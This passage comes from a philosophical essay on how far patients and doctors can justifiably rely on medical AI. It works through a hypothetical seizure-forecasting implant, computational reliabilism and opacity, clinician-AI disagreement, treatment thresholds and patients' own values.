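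Trusting an authority uncritically is most dangerous when the authority is a bad one. Lackey's examples are people who were raised among terrorists or white supremacists and so learned to regard the wrong people as authorities. If the verdicts of these supposed authorities replace all of a follower's other reasons, the follower seems to have nothing left to correct the mistake with. Jäger points out that this objection applies only to purely subjective definitions of authority. Under Jäger's own definition, a racist preacher was never an authority. This answers the objection to the theory but doesn't help followers who can't tell real authorities from false ones.

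Grundmann's answer is more practical. Preemption leaves people free to use reasons from outside the authority's domain, including other experts' opinions, logical errors in what the authority says, and knowledge from other fields. If a doctor prescribes thousands of pills, as in Jäger's earlier example, the patient can reason that she would have heard of such prescriptions if doctors ever gave them. But Grundmann accepts that a patient in an isolated community, without access to other medical opinions, might have no reason to reject the advice. He suggests that when so much is at stake she may need a second doctor's opinion before acting, though she may be unable to get one.

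A seizure patient who depends on her implant is in a similar position. If the red light stayed on for three weeks and she had no seizures, that would count against the implant on either view, because it is evidence about the implant's record. She could also ask the manufacturer, or notice that a low battery might explain the light. Grundmann would not let her reject the warning merely because it seems absurd. He argues that many true claims seem absurd to laypeople, and that evidence the verdict has already defeated can't be used to defeat the verdict.

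Lange thinks algorithms make these problems worse because they don't show the signs that help people catch a human authority's mistakes, such as hesitation or incoherent reasoning. A light looks the same whether the signal behind it is clean or noisy, unless engineers have added a separate indicator of signal quality.

### Losing one's own grounds

Preemption also seems to require people to give up good reasons. Suppose a doctor has diagnosed pneumonia from a patient's cough, fever and chest sounds, and the algorithm then gives the same diagnosis. According to preemption, she should stop basing her diagnosis on those findings and base it only on the algorithm's output. Jäger considers this a step backwards. If the software later turned out to be faulty, she would need her original reasons again.

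Grundmann can reply that a replaced reason remains in the doctor's mind, and she only has to stop using it while the authority's verdict stands. If she learns that the software was faulty, she can return to the chest sounds, but only if she listened to the patient's chest in the first place. A doctor who sees the algorithm's answer first may never collect reasons of her own, and one who is out of practice may no longer be able to. Lange argues that the total evidence view helps to preserve doctors' skills because it requires them to stay involved. It does give them a reason to form their own opinions, though busy doctors may not have the time.

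People may also want to understand the answer they are given. Jäger describes a "Socratic authority", who helps others see how their reasons fit together and need not know the answer. He notes that teachers usually want pupils to find out where their own reasoning went wrong, and would be disappointed if the pupils merely copied the conclusion. Grundmann replies that a layperson can accept the expert's answer first and work on understanding it afterwards. This is reasonable advice for a student whose teacher is willing to explain, but the implant gives no reasons, so a patient who wants to understand her seizures still needs her neurologist.

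### When there is nothing to replace

For a patient with no aura and no other evidence about the afternoon, the two views largely coincide. Under preemption, she should replace her other reasons with the implant's verdict, but she has none to replace. The total evidence view requires her to weigh all her evidence, and the verdict is all she has. Critics such as Jäger, who accept preemption for people who are otherwise clueless, can agree with preemptionists about her case even in principle.

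She still knows roughly how often she has seizures. A sensible preemptionist would tell her to believe the warning only as strongly as the implant's record supports, which for her is 32%. That figure already takes her seizure rate into account, and the total evidence view gives the same number. Preemption would be very bad advice if it meant ignoring her seizure rate and treating every red light as a sure sign of a seizure, because most of the warnings in the earlier example were false alarms.

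The two views can still differ when new information arrives. Both allow her to stop relying on the light if she learns that an electrode is broken, since this concerns the implant's reliability. But suppose the blue light is on and she has an odd feeling in her stomach she has never had before. On Zagzebski's unrestricted version of preemption, the verdict replaces this reason too. Grundmann would let her use it if she had reason to think it was evidence the implant lacked. On the total evidence view, she can give it a little weight straight away, which may be enough to make her wait if she is about to climb a ladder.

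The views also differ over whether she should keep looking for other evidence. If the implant's verdict will replace whatever she finds, she gains nothing by keeping a diary of possible triggers or asking her husband to watch for changes in her behaviour. On Pozzi and colleagues' reading, Keren's definition treats an authority's word as something to follow "instead of looking for (additional) evidence". Under preemption, she still has reasons to check the implant's record or look for a second authority. The total evidence view also gives her a reason to look for weaker sources, as long as their errors are independent. For a patient whose only evidence is an algorithm, this is probably the most important practical difference between the views.

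### Lange's four conditions

Lange proposes a rule that tells users to defer to an AI authority by default, but to withhold or reconsider their deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

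Lange presents this as a total evidence view, but it overlaps with Grundmann's restricted preemption despite the different labels. Lange and Grundmann both hold that people should follow the authority in ordinary cases, except when a question is outside its domain, experts disagree or there is evidence it lacked. They differ more clearly over what a user should do with her remaining reasons. Lange thinks she should combine them with the output, while Grundmann thinks she should set them aside.

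A patient alone with her implant is best placed to notice evidence that the implant did not use. She knows whether she missed her tablets, slept badly or has a fever. To use this knowledge, she needs to know what the implant measures and whether these factors affect her risk. A neurologist could explain both in advance.

The patient can recognise some cases outside the algorithm's domain. Her implant forecasts seizures, so she shouldn't consult it about whether to change her medication. She may also know that she has started a new drug since the last retraining, but not whether the drug alters the patterns the algorithm relies on. If engineers trained the algorithm on too few night-time recordings, she will probably never find out unless they tell her.

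Recurring errors are harder for her to detect because she could easily miss a serious decline in sensitivity, as the earlier calculations showed, and because a preventive drug could hide whether a warning was correct.

The condition about a conflicting authority gives her no protection, because if the implant is her only source, nothing comparable can disagree with it. The lack of disagreement is then no evidence that the implant is right, but under Lange's rule she still defers to it, just as she would if several good sources had agreed.

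The rule therefore works best for users who have help. For a lone patient, the clinic and the manufacturer would have to look for most of the exceptions by testing the electrodes and reviewing the recordings, and warn her when the algorithm needs retraining. Lange accepts something like this, since he says a system qualifies as an authority only if it comes with continuing reliability checks and a means of detecting problems. He expects few current systems to meet this standard.

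### When a clinician disagrees

A doctor can at least compare the algorithm's answer with her own. Pozzi and colleagues discuss three proposals for what she should do when the answers differ, and test them on an invented case. A 75-year-old patient arrives at the emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Untreated, acute pulmonary embolism can kill as many as 30% of patients, but very small clots may not always need treatment. The usual drugs reduce clotting, which increases the risk of bleeding. This patient has kidney disease and has bled from the gut before. An imaginary AI system called PE-TER recommends a full dose of the drugs. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, prefers to give none and monitor the patient closely.

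One proposal is to defer to the algorithm. Pozzi and colleagues attribute a mild version to Grote and Berens, who imagined a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify a patch of skin differently with similar confidence. Grote and Berens thought the choice was hard because the dermatologist can't see how the algorithm reached its answer. But they suggested that deferring "would seem like a reasonable choice", because developers had probably trained and validated the algorithm on several experts' opinions. This is a weaker reason to defer than a better track record would be. An algorithm trained on experts' opinions can learn their shared mistakes, and the dermatologist may know something about the patient that the image doesn't show.

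Pozzi and colleagues object that PE-TER and Dr Parker rely on different evidence. PE-TER can compare the patient with many similar ones, while Dr Parker can see that the patient is stable and hear that he fears bleeding because of what happened before. This is a good reason not to defer automatically. But the case doesn't test the strongest argument for deference, because Pozzi and colleagues stipulate that PE-TER performs about as well as human clinicians, so by Jäger's standard it would not be an authority for Dr Parker.

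Another proposal is that doctors should overrule the AI. Many guidelines require that a human be able to do this, but Pozzi and colleagues complain that the guidelines don't specify when a human should. Overruling a machine can also cause harm. They cite the 2015 Smiler rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, which seriously injured five people after staff overrode a computerised safety system. The earlier figures imply the same for diagnosis, since a doctor who overruled the better algorithm whenever the two disagreed would be wrong in 79% of those cases.

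Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a physician whose diagnosis conflicts with the AI's must get a second opinion from another physician. Physicians can exchange reasons and share responsibility with each other, but not with an algorithm. Pozzi and colleagues respond that a patient with a clot may not be able to wait, and that the second physician may recommend a third treatment.

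A second opinion can also make the results worse. Suppose the second doctor is also right 70% of the time, with errors independent of everyone else's. In the 340 disagreements from the earlier example, she would side with her colleague 130 times, and the algorithm would be right in 81 of those cases. If the hospital let the majority decide, it would get 868 of the 1,000 cases right, compared with 900 if it always followed the algorithm. The second doctor would have to be right more than 79% of the time for the vote to help. The rule is more promising if the hospital asks a specialist, or if the second doctor examines the patient and finds something new.

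The rule also does nothing about false confirmation, here the 30 cases in which the doctor and the algorithm agree on the wrong answer. Pozzi and colleagues make a similar criticism.

They suggest first asking what the disagreement is about. If the doctor and the AI used different evidence, the doctor can consider what each of them missed. She can repeat a test, or change her mind only partly. Dr Parker might choose a short course of the drug, which is neither her original plan nor PE-TER's recommendation. This could be a sensible compromise, but it is not automatically safer than either of those options, because it carries some of the bleeding risk and may protect less well against another clot. If the disagreement is about how much bleeding risk is acceptable, PE-TER's better record of predicting clots does not make its answer better.

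Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol could deal with every kind of disagreement. They are probably right about treatment, but a doctor on a night shift still needs to know what to do if she can't resolve a disagreement in time. On a factual question where the algorithm has a much better record, she could follow its answer unless she can name something important that it left out. Pozzi and colleagues think AI output can be the sole evidence only in exceptional cases, such as software that detects diabetic eye disease from images. The seizure implant is another exception, and its wearer usually has no doctor at hand to disagree with it.

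## Can reliability without explanation justify relying on an algorithm?

When the red light on a seizure implant comes on, the wearer learns that her risk is high but not why, and her neurologist can't tell her either. If she believes the warning, it is because the device has a good record. Some philosophers think that record is enough to justify her belief, while others think somebody owes her an explanation first.

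An algorithm is opaque when its users, and often its developers, cannot follow how it reached its output. Durán and Jongsma (2021) explain in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that opacity has several causes. NarxCare's opioid score is opaque partly because its maker keeps key parts secret. A large neural network stays opaque even if its developers publish everything, because nobody can trace so many calculations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* distinguishes two problems with such networks. Experts may be unable to say how the training data produced the model's settings (training opacity), or why the model gives a particular output for a particular input (inference opacity).

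The Melbourne algorithms were less opaque than this. An engineer could list the 16 numbers behind a red light and find the earlier recordings they most resembled. But that would not explain why such a pattern tends to come before this patient's seizures.

### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A person with good eyesight is justified in believing that there is a tree in front of her, even if she doesn't know how vision works. Durán and Jongsma defend a version for algorithms called computational reliabilism, which holds that doctors are justified in believing an opaque algorithm's output if the algorithm gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is "dose-AI", an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Hospital staff can't follow its calculations, but its reliability justifies them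 in believing that a dose is right.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that making an algorithm transparent doesn't remove the need for this justification. Developers often explain a complex algorithm with a second, simpler program that shows which inputs mattered. A doctor then needs a reason to believe that the second program represents the first one correctly, and a convincing heat map is not such a reason. This is a good objection to explanations that developers add afterwards, but it is weaker against algorithms simple enough to follow directly. Even then, being able to read a rule doesn't show that the rule is a good one.

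Being right "most of the time" is a poor standard for forecasts. In the earlier example, the implant gave the right signal on 9,000 afternoons out of 10,000, but a broken implant that never gave a warning would be right on 9,500. Most of the working implant's red lights were false alarms, so its wearer would not be justified in believing that a seizure was coming. She could be justified in believing that her risk was about 32%, as long as seizures followed about 32% of the warnings. The process has to be reliable about probabilities because her belief should be about the probability of a seizure.

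A good record can also be due to luck. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) therefore defines reliability as a tendency to produce true outputs, not just a history of producing them. Suppose eleven patients each have an implant that turns on a red light at random for a third of the time, and each patient has three seizures. The chance that all three of a given patient's seizures will come during a red light is only 1 in 27. But there is a 34% chance that this will happen to at least one of the eleven, whose useless implant will then seem perfect.

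On Durán's definition, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, whatever she knows about the algorithm. Two women could have the same implant with the same good record, except that an electrode in one implant broke this morning and nobody has noticed. Only the woman whose implant still works is justified in believing her red light, although neither woman can tell the difference. This may be acceptable as a theory of justification, but a woman deciding whether to swim can only use the evidence of reliability that she or her clinic has.

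### Looking for signs of reliability

Durán and Jongsma call this evidence "reliability indicators". They take four from earlier work on computer simulations (counting verification and validation as one) and add a fifth, transparency, which they consider helpful but not enough by itself. The right-hand column of the table shows how these indicators apply to the implant.

| Indicator | What it involves | How to check it for a seizure implant |
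|---|---|---|
| Verification | Comparing the program's results with known solutions | Play test signals with a known result into the handheld unit and confirm that the right light comes on |
| Validation | Comparing results with data from the world | Count how often seizures followed each light, using recordings kept out of training |
| Robustness analysis | Finding out whether results come from quirks of the model | Add noise or remove an electrode, and measure how much the forecasts change |
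| History of use | Learning from earlier successes and failures | Find out how long earlier patients' algorithms stayed accurate and why some failed |
| Expert knowledge | Drawing on the judgment of competent people | Have several neurologists mark the same seizures independently, and have outside engineers review the settings |
| Transparency | Examining as much of the inner workings as possible | Find out whether the forecasts depend on brain activity or on something irrelevant, such as a loose wire |

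None of these checks requires anyone to know whether this afternoon's warning is correct. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that measures of accuracy are never available when a decision is made, because they depend on knowing the right answers. The patient needs the algorithm because she doesn't have the right answer.

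Validation is the most important check on the implant, and it is possible because the electrodes record whether a seizure follows. Some algorithms never get such a test. A program that estimates what an unconscious patient would have wanted could be free of coding errors, insensitive to noise and built by experts, and still be wrong about most patients. If nobody learns the right answers, the other indicators can't replace validation.

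Good validation results can also mislead if the algorithm is predicting the wrong thing. Durán discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Durán argues that this does not justify anyone in believing that a particular person is a criminal, since criminality depends on laws and social circumstances that the network did not use. The network may only have learned how the two sets of photographs differed. Seizures are a much clearer target, but opioid misuse shares some of the problems of criminality because people can disagree about what counts as misuse.

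An algorithm may also be reliable only in some places. Durán's example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose recommendations often differed from those of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark. This disagreement is a reason not to assume that success in one country will carry over to another, though it does not prove that Watson was wrong. Durán admits that he has no general method for ranking the indicators or settling conflicts between them. With the implant, at least, a bad validation result should outweigh the other indicators.

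### Is validation enough?

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, sets out two opposing positions. According to the Validation View, clinicians are justified in using a black-box device's output if the device has passed the kind of safety and reliability tests required of drugs and medical devices. According to the Explanation View, they are justified only if they can also get an explanation of why the device produced that output.

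Supporters of the Validation View compare algorithms to aspirin and lithium, which doctors prescribed without knowing how they worked. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) add paracetamol and argue that people trust such drugs because of clinical trials and because they believe the regulator wants to protect patients. The comparison therefore supports trusting an algorithm only if competent institutions have tested it in a similar way.

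This is a demanding standard, because drug trials measure whether patients do better, not just whether an output was correct. By that standard, the Melbourne trial was disappointing because it found no clear benefit for patients. A defender could reply that nobody asks for proof that thermometers make people healthier. That reply is fair if the question is whether to believe the forecast, but it gives no reason to think the implant will help the patient.

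Another difference, less important than it seems, is that a drug trial supports a general claim, while the implant's output concerns one woman on one afternoon. A doctor who prescribes lithium also has to apply a general result to one patient, but she can look up who took part in the lithium trials and consider whether her patient is similar. She can do the same with an algorithm's validation study, though if the algorithm is opaque she can't tell which of her patient's characteristics affected the output. The Melbourne implant largely avoids this problem because engineers trained each algorithm on its wearer's own recordings. The wearer only has to ask whether her brain is behaving as it did when the engineers tested the algorithm, not whether she resembles other patients.

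Past reliability may not be enough to justify relying on an algorithm that nobody can explain. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) notes that aspirin's mechanism stays the same, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Algorithms that don't change can also become unreliable. Véliz and colleagues imagine one that correctly learns that people living near a toxic factory are more likely to have a serious form of cancer. Five years later the factory has closed, but the algorithm still treats doubtful scans from that area as serious, and some patients have unnecessary surgery. Nobody notices, because once surgeons have removed a tumour, they can't find out whether it would have been harmless.

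Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised trials, not Durán and Jongsma's indicators, could reveal this overtreatment. This contrast is too sharp, because a randomised trial is one way to validate an algorithm. Drugs too can stop working, as antibiotics do when bacteria become resistant. The comparison with drugs holds despite these examples, but only if somebody keeps testing the algorithm once it is in use.

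Retraining creates a further difficulty because it replaces an algorithm that has a track record with one that has none. Engineers can test the new version on stored recordings or validate the retraining procedure by measuring how often it produces a version that works. In Melbourne, the original training produced a good enough algorithm for 11 of 14 patients. If retraining succeeded at a similar rate, the fact that engineers had followed the usual procedure would be a poor reason to trust an untested version.

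Philosophers call this difficulty the generality problem, and reliabilists face it everywhere. A red light comes from a particular software version, training method and type of implant, and each may have a different success rate. Philosophers have no agreed rule for choosing which rate to use. For the patient, the rate for the most specific category with enough data is probably the best guide.

### From justified belief to justified action

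Durán and Jongsma accept that being justified in believing something doesn't by itself justify acting on it. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups believe the algorithm and want to keep the baby safe, so making the algorithm more reliable would not necessarily settle their disagreement. Babic and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that predicts when patients will die. Even if doctors have good reason to believe a prediction, they still have to decide whether to tell the patient.

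Belief and action are harder to separate when an output that looks factual already contains a value judgment. Véliz and colleagues point out that a diagnostic algorithm may be based on a particular idea of a normal body. If an opaque algorithm recommends a course of chemotherapy, the patient may be unable to find out whether the recommendation is based on the assumption that she would accept more pain for a longer life. Even the red light depends on such a judgment, because its designers had to decide how many false alarms were acceptable.

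Ordinary accuracy tests can miss a poor judgment about what an algorithm should predict. Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019 that an American algorithm used patients' expected medical costs to decide who needed extra care. At the same expected cost, Black patients were sicker than white patients, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. This problem would remain even if the cost predictions were accurate. Tracing the algorithm's calculations would not have been enough to reveal it without also asking whether cost was the right thing to predict.

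### Doctors who cannot explain

Some ethicists think that a doctor who relies on an opaque algorithm fails the patient even if the output is correct. They argue roughly as follows:

1. Doctors owe their patients effective care that respects their dignity and autonomy.
2. To provide such care, a doctor must be able to explain a diagnosis or a recommended treatment.
3. A doctor who takes a decision from an opaque algorithm can't explain it.
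4. So doctors should generally not use opaque algorithms in this way.

Explanations can help patients accept bad news, choose between treatments and keep taking a drug despite unpleasant side effects, and the second step rests on these benefits. Defenders of the argument allow exceptions for doctors who can confirm the output independently, much as a writer checks a spellchecker's suggestion, and for patients so ill that they have little to lose.

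Neither exception covers the seizure implant. But the argument is most convincing when the alternative is a decision that the patient's doctor could explain. A woman with no aura would have no forecast without the implant, so taking it away would not give her an explanation. Her neurologist can still explain what the light means, how often it is wrong and what she can do when it comes on. Most of the benefits that the ethicists describe come from explanations like these.

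Durán and Jongsma add that doctors use MRI scanners without fully understanding how they work. The comparison is imperfect because a doctor can see a tumour on the scan and show it to the patient, whereas the red light shows only the conclusion.

The argument is much stronger when an algorithm recommends a treatment. Holm takes up a case from Bjerring and Busch in which an opaque system advises a woman with breast cancer to have both breasts removed. Her doctor can list the side effects but can't say why this option is better than the others. Being told that the system is accurate does little to help her choose. Holm concludes that decisions shared by doctors and patients require explanations, but accepts that validated accuracy may be enough for some other decisions.

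In *The Deception of Certainty*, Funer (2022) objects that nobody can question an opaque algorithm. A patient can ask her doctor for reasons and judge whether they are plausible, which helps her decide whether to trust him. If an algorithm's output conflicts with the doctor's judgment, he can't examine the reasons behind it, and Funer thinks this results in a stalemate. Funer would therefore require more insight into an algorithm the more a decision depends on values and affects the patient's life, but would allow opaque outputs for narrowly medical decisions.

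A doctor can resolve a disagreement with the algorithm if he knows how often each of them is wrong. He and the patient can also deliberate even though the forecast comes without reasons. The patient and her neurologist can decide in advance what she will do when the light turns red, and she can question him about the implant's record. But Funer is right that something is missing, because questioning a doctor sometimes exposes a mistake in the case at hand, such as a misread chart, and discussing the implant's general record can't do that.

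### What a patient might be owed

People who say that a patient deserves an explanation may mean an explanation of how the algorithm works, why this output is correct, or why it is reasonable to rely on it. These are often conflated in the arguments above, although giving the patient one may not help with the others.

Babic and colleagues think it is usually a mistake to demand to know how an algorithm works. They compare assessing an algorithm to hearing an appeal against a judge's decision. The appeals court considers whether the judge's stated reasons are sound, not what actually motivated the judge. Philosophers similarly distinguish motivating reasons, which lead someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. Babic and colleagues call an algorithm justifiable if good normative reasons support the way people use it, including how its benefits and harms are distributed.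 They argue that people can trust an algorithm that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

They also imagine a simple, open algorithm for allocating donor organs that is fair except that it lowers a patient's chances if she drives a red sports car. Understanding this algorithm would make people trust it less, so transparency doesn't guarantee trust. But the example also shows that transparency is useful, because anyone who could read the rule would find the flaw immediately, while with an opaque algorithm somebody would have to notice it in the results.

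*AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* argues that transparency provides the wrong kind of information, because patients need to understand why a recommendation suits their values. Suppose an algorithm recommends palliative care to a man with advanced cancer, partly because of his ethnic group. Learning that his ethnic group was a factor might alarm him without helping him decide. He needs to know that chemotherapy would probably spoil his enjoyment of food, which he values more than a longer life.

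Some defenders of justifiability suggest adding a second AI program to supply such reasons, but that program could also find plausible reasons for wrong answers. Suppose one algorithm is right 99% of the time but gives no reasons, and another gives reasons but is right only 80% of the time. If they disagree on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, the odds are about 25 to 1 that the one without reasons is right. The other algorithm's reasons could still outweigh those odds, but only if the user can tell a conclusive reason from one that merely sounds good.

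The man with cancer can compare a recommendation with his values, but whether a forecast is correct depends on the facts. To show the implant's wearer why today's red light is correct, someone would have to identify what made a seizure likely. That would be further evidence, so the algorithm would no longer be her only source. When an algorithm is the only evidence, nobody can explain to the patient why its output is correct.

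Her clinic can still explain, at least in outline, how the algorithm works, which may help her or the engineers notice a fault but won't confirm the warning. The clinic can also explain why it is reasonable to rely on the implant. It could tell her that seizures followed about a third of her red lights in recordings kept out of training, that the current version passed its tests last month, that the electrodes are working, and that she should call before starting a new drug. It would need different evidence for each patient. A full explanation of the software from the Melbourne engineers would not have given the three patients whose algorithms failed a good reason to rely on it.

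## From a correct prediction to the right choice for this patient

Suppose two women, Anna and Ruth, have the same kind of seizure implant with the same track record, and both see a red warning light after lunch. As in the earlier example, both know that seizures follow about 32% of such warnings. Each carries a fast-acting drug. Anna may be right to take it and Ruth may be right not to, because the forecast doesn't include how bad a seizure, or an afternoon of drowsiness from the drug, would be for either of them.

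### The treatment threshold

Doctors can calculate how likely a condition has to be before treatment is worthwhile. *The threshold model revisited* describes the classic method, by Pauker and Kassirer, which finds the probability at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. Let B be the benefit of taking the drug when a seizure is coming, after allowing for side effects, and let H be the harm of taking it needlessly. If the probability of a seizure is p, the expected benefit is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. These are equal when

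p = H / (H + B)

and the patient should take the drug if the probability is higher than this. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes the same threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), which makes it easier to see that only the ratio of benefit to harm matters.

Anna works from home and can sleep until the drug wears off. Her H is 1 and her B is 4, so her threshold is 1/5, or 20%, and she should take the drug. Ruth looks after two small children alone, and a drowsy afternoon is much worse for her. Her H is 3 and her B is 4, so her threshold is 3/7, or about 43%, and she should not take it. Over 100 warnings, taking the drug would gain Anna 4 on 32 afternoons and lose her 1 on the other 68, which leaves her 60 better off. Ruth would gain 128 in total and lose 204, which leaves her 76 worse off.

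Neither woman disputes the forecast. A neurologist who told both of them to take the drug would be giving Ruth the wrong advice, however much he knew about epilepsy.

Ruth's implant can still be useful, because each precaution has a different threshold. If getting out of a swimming pool has a harm of 1 and a benefit of 99, the threshold is 1%, so a red light is reason enough for her to get out, though not to take the drug.

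Few people could put exact numbers on H and B, but they don't need to. After a 32% warning, Ruth only has to judge whether the benefit is more than about twice the harm. The formula assumes that she cares only about the average outcome, but some people accept a worse average to avoid the worst outcome. Weiss Goitiandia, in *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk seeking patients*, reports the philosopher Nicholas Makins's argument that the patient's attitude to risk should count here, not the doctor's. If Ruth is very cautious about seizures, she could reasonably take the drug at 32% after all.

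### The trade-off inside an alarm

*Rational decision making in medicine* describes the threshold as the link between evidence, which comes in degrees, and the yes-or-no choice of whether a patient takes a drug. When software turns a risk estimate into a red light, its designers have already chosen a threshold for the user. A light that comes on at an estimated risk of 10% suits a precaution whose benefit is nine times its harm, but if the benefit and harm are equal, the suitable threshold is 50%.

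Suppose engineers reset the implant so that it catches 98% of seizures instead of 90%, but its specificity falls from 90% to 70%. Over 10,000 afternoons, it would give warnings before 490 seizures instead of 450, and 2,850 false alarms instead of 950. Each additional seizure caught would come with about 48 more false alarms. The new setting would be better for deciding whether to leave a pool but worse for deciding whether to take the drug. A red light would now mean only a 15% risk of a seizure, so even Anna should no longer take the drug in response.

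No single setting suits both decisions. The designers could show the estimated risk as a percentage and let each patient apply her own thresholds, as long as the estimates were well calibrated.

### Rankings and the patient's own values

Ranking treatments involves the same kind of trade-off. IBM's Watson for Oncology sorted cancer treatments into green, amber and red groups and ranked them by how long patients survived without the disease. In *Computer knows best?*, McDougall (2019) objects that such a ranking depends on one value, living longer, which the patient did not choose and may not know about. She warns of a return to paternalism, with the computer in the doctor's old role.

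Suppose one treatment gives a patient an 80% chance of being free of cancer after five years, but leaves 30% of patients with permanently numb hands. Another gives a 75% chance, but leaves only 5% with numb hands. A ranking by cancer-free survival favors the first. But a pianist should prefer the second if she thinks numb hands would be more than a fifth as bad as the cancer coming back, because it lowers her risk of numb hands by 25 percentage points and raises her risk of cancer by only 5.

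McDougall wants "value-flexible" systems, which would rank treatments using each patient's own values. Watson only advised doctors, who were free to discuss its list with their patients, but McDougall argues that the patients' values would then be a reaction to a ranking somebody else had made. How much this matters depends on what the patient is told. The pianist can easily reorder the treatments if she sees both the survival figures and the side effects, but not if a hurried doctor reads her only the top line.

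Value-flexible tools now exist. *Personalise antidepressant treatment for unipolar depression* sets out the plan for PETRUSHKA, a web tool in which patients indicate the side effects they most want to avoid, such as sedation or sexual problems, and antidepressants are ranked accordingly. The University of Oxford's *Digital tool personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026) reports a successful randomised trial with more than 500 adults in Brazil, Canada and the UK. Because the tool combines patients' preferences with clinical predictions, the trial's success doesn't show how much the preferences contributed.

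General-purpose language models are harder to inspect, because nobody wrote down the trade-offs they make. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) inferred them by making 12 models choose between options in 50 clinical cases, ten times each. After repeating the test with a newer OpenAI model in July, the researchers concluded that a model's values are specific to its version. A hospital that installs an update may therefore unintentionally change the trade-offs behind the model's recommendations.

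A model might adapt its recommendation to a patient's stated values, but mentioning them does not show that it has. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) sets out a test that adds a stated preference, such as quality of life over length of life, to an otherwise identical case and scores how aggressive the recommended treatment is. The test separately records whether the model acknowledges the preference and whether it reports that the preference influenced its recommendation.

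### Does deference conflict with patient-centred medicine?

Patient-centred medicine is the ideal that doctors should treat patients as people with their own values and as partners in decisions. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that this ideal conflicts with deferring to a superior algorithm:

1. AI systems will become more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than doctors on some medical questions.
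2. A doctor who knows of such a system ought, other things being equal, to adopt its verdict.
3. Some of these systems will be black boxes, whose verdicts nobody can explain.
4. In patient-centred medicine, a doctor has to give the patient the explanations she needs for an informed decision.
5. So a doctor who adopts a black box's verdict can't fully practise patient-centred medicine.

Bjerring and Busch assume the first premise for the sake of argument, and evidence already supports it for some forecasts and written cases. The second premise must be restricted, because a good record at predicting cancer is a reason to adopt a system's estimate of a woman's risk, but not its opinion on whether she should have surgery. Bjerring and Busch mostly accept this. They say that if a recommendation conflicts with a patient's values, she and her doctor can look for another treatment, and the conflict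 that concerns them is instead about explanation.

They imagine a patient, Mary, to whom a black-box system assigns a 92% risk of aggressive breast cancer. When she asks why her risk is so high, her doctor can tell her only that the system is very accurate. Mary may badly want a better answer, and one would be useful if she could change the cause. But she can compare 92% with her own threshold for preventive treatment without knowing why her risk is high. The fourth premise is therefore too strong if it means that every informed decision requires an explanation of the prediction. Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, similarly argues that rigorous validation can partly provide the kind of explainability that autonomy requires.

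Holm discussed another version of Mary's case, in which the system recommends removing both breasts. If she would prefer a different treatment and the system only ranks the options, she can't tell how much she would risk by choosing that treatment. She needs to know each option's chance of success and what counts as success. She could then make a reasonably informed choice, although she still couldn't check whether the ranking depended on something that doesn't apply to her.

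Bjerring and Busch add that patients may refuse advice nobody can explain. Suppose a black box recommends a treatment that works for 90% of those who take it, but only half of patients accept it. A treatment that works for 70% and that nine in ten accept would help 63% of patients, compared with 45% for the first. A doctor would still do better to describe both and let the patient choose than to recommend the less effective one, since a patient who is willing to take the 90% treatment has no reason to settle for less.

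In *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Gundersen and Bærøe (2022) say that to share a decision with a patient, a doctor has to understand the patient's condition, have grounds to trust the evidence, understand the benefits and harms, and explain them clearly. They criticise the idea that she can meet these requirements by treating an AI's output as ordinary evidence, like a laboratory result, and want doctors to work with AI designers instead. The comparison with a laboratory result seems fair for a well-calibrated risk, but it fails for a ranked list, which unlike a laboratory result contains somebody else's decision about how much a longer life is worth.

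### A correct reading and bad advice

Philosophers who study predictive implants describe a woman whose device monitors her long-term, treatment-resistant depression. After her mother dies, the device recommends an antidepressant. If she trusts it blindly, she will take the drug, even though deep sadness is probably the most appropriate response to her loss and not grieving might harm her more.

The device may have read her brain activity correctly, but its advice can still be wrong, because its designers assumed that a low mood is something to treat. The probability that she is in a very low mood may be close to 100%, but B in the formula has changed. If relieving her grief would do her no good, B is zero, the threshold is 100%, and no reading could justify the drug.

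The example is less clear if the woman is both grieving and relapsing into depression. Her history gives her good reason to take that possibility seriously, and a device that can't distinguish grief from a relapse can't settle it. She could discuss the reading with her doctor, who might suggest waiting a few weeks. Unlike the wearer of a seizure implant, she has important evidence of her own, since she knows that her mother has died. The designers could make this evidence easier to use by having the device display "your mood has been very low for six days" separately from any suggestion about drugs.

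### Predicting what an unconscious patient would want

Anna, Ruth and the bereaved woman can all say what matters to them. Now suppose an elderly woman is unconscious after a severe stroke, and doctors have to decide whether to attempt resuscitation if her heart stops. She has no relatives and left no written instructions. Normally a relative would try to choose as she would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgment. Doctors could act in her best interests instead, but those may depend on how she would weigh a longer life against severe disability.

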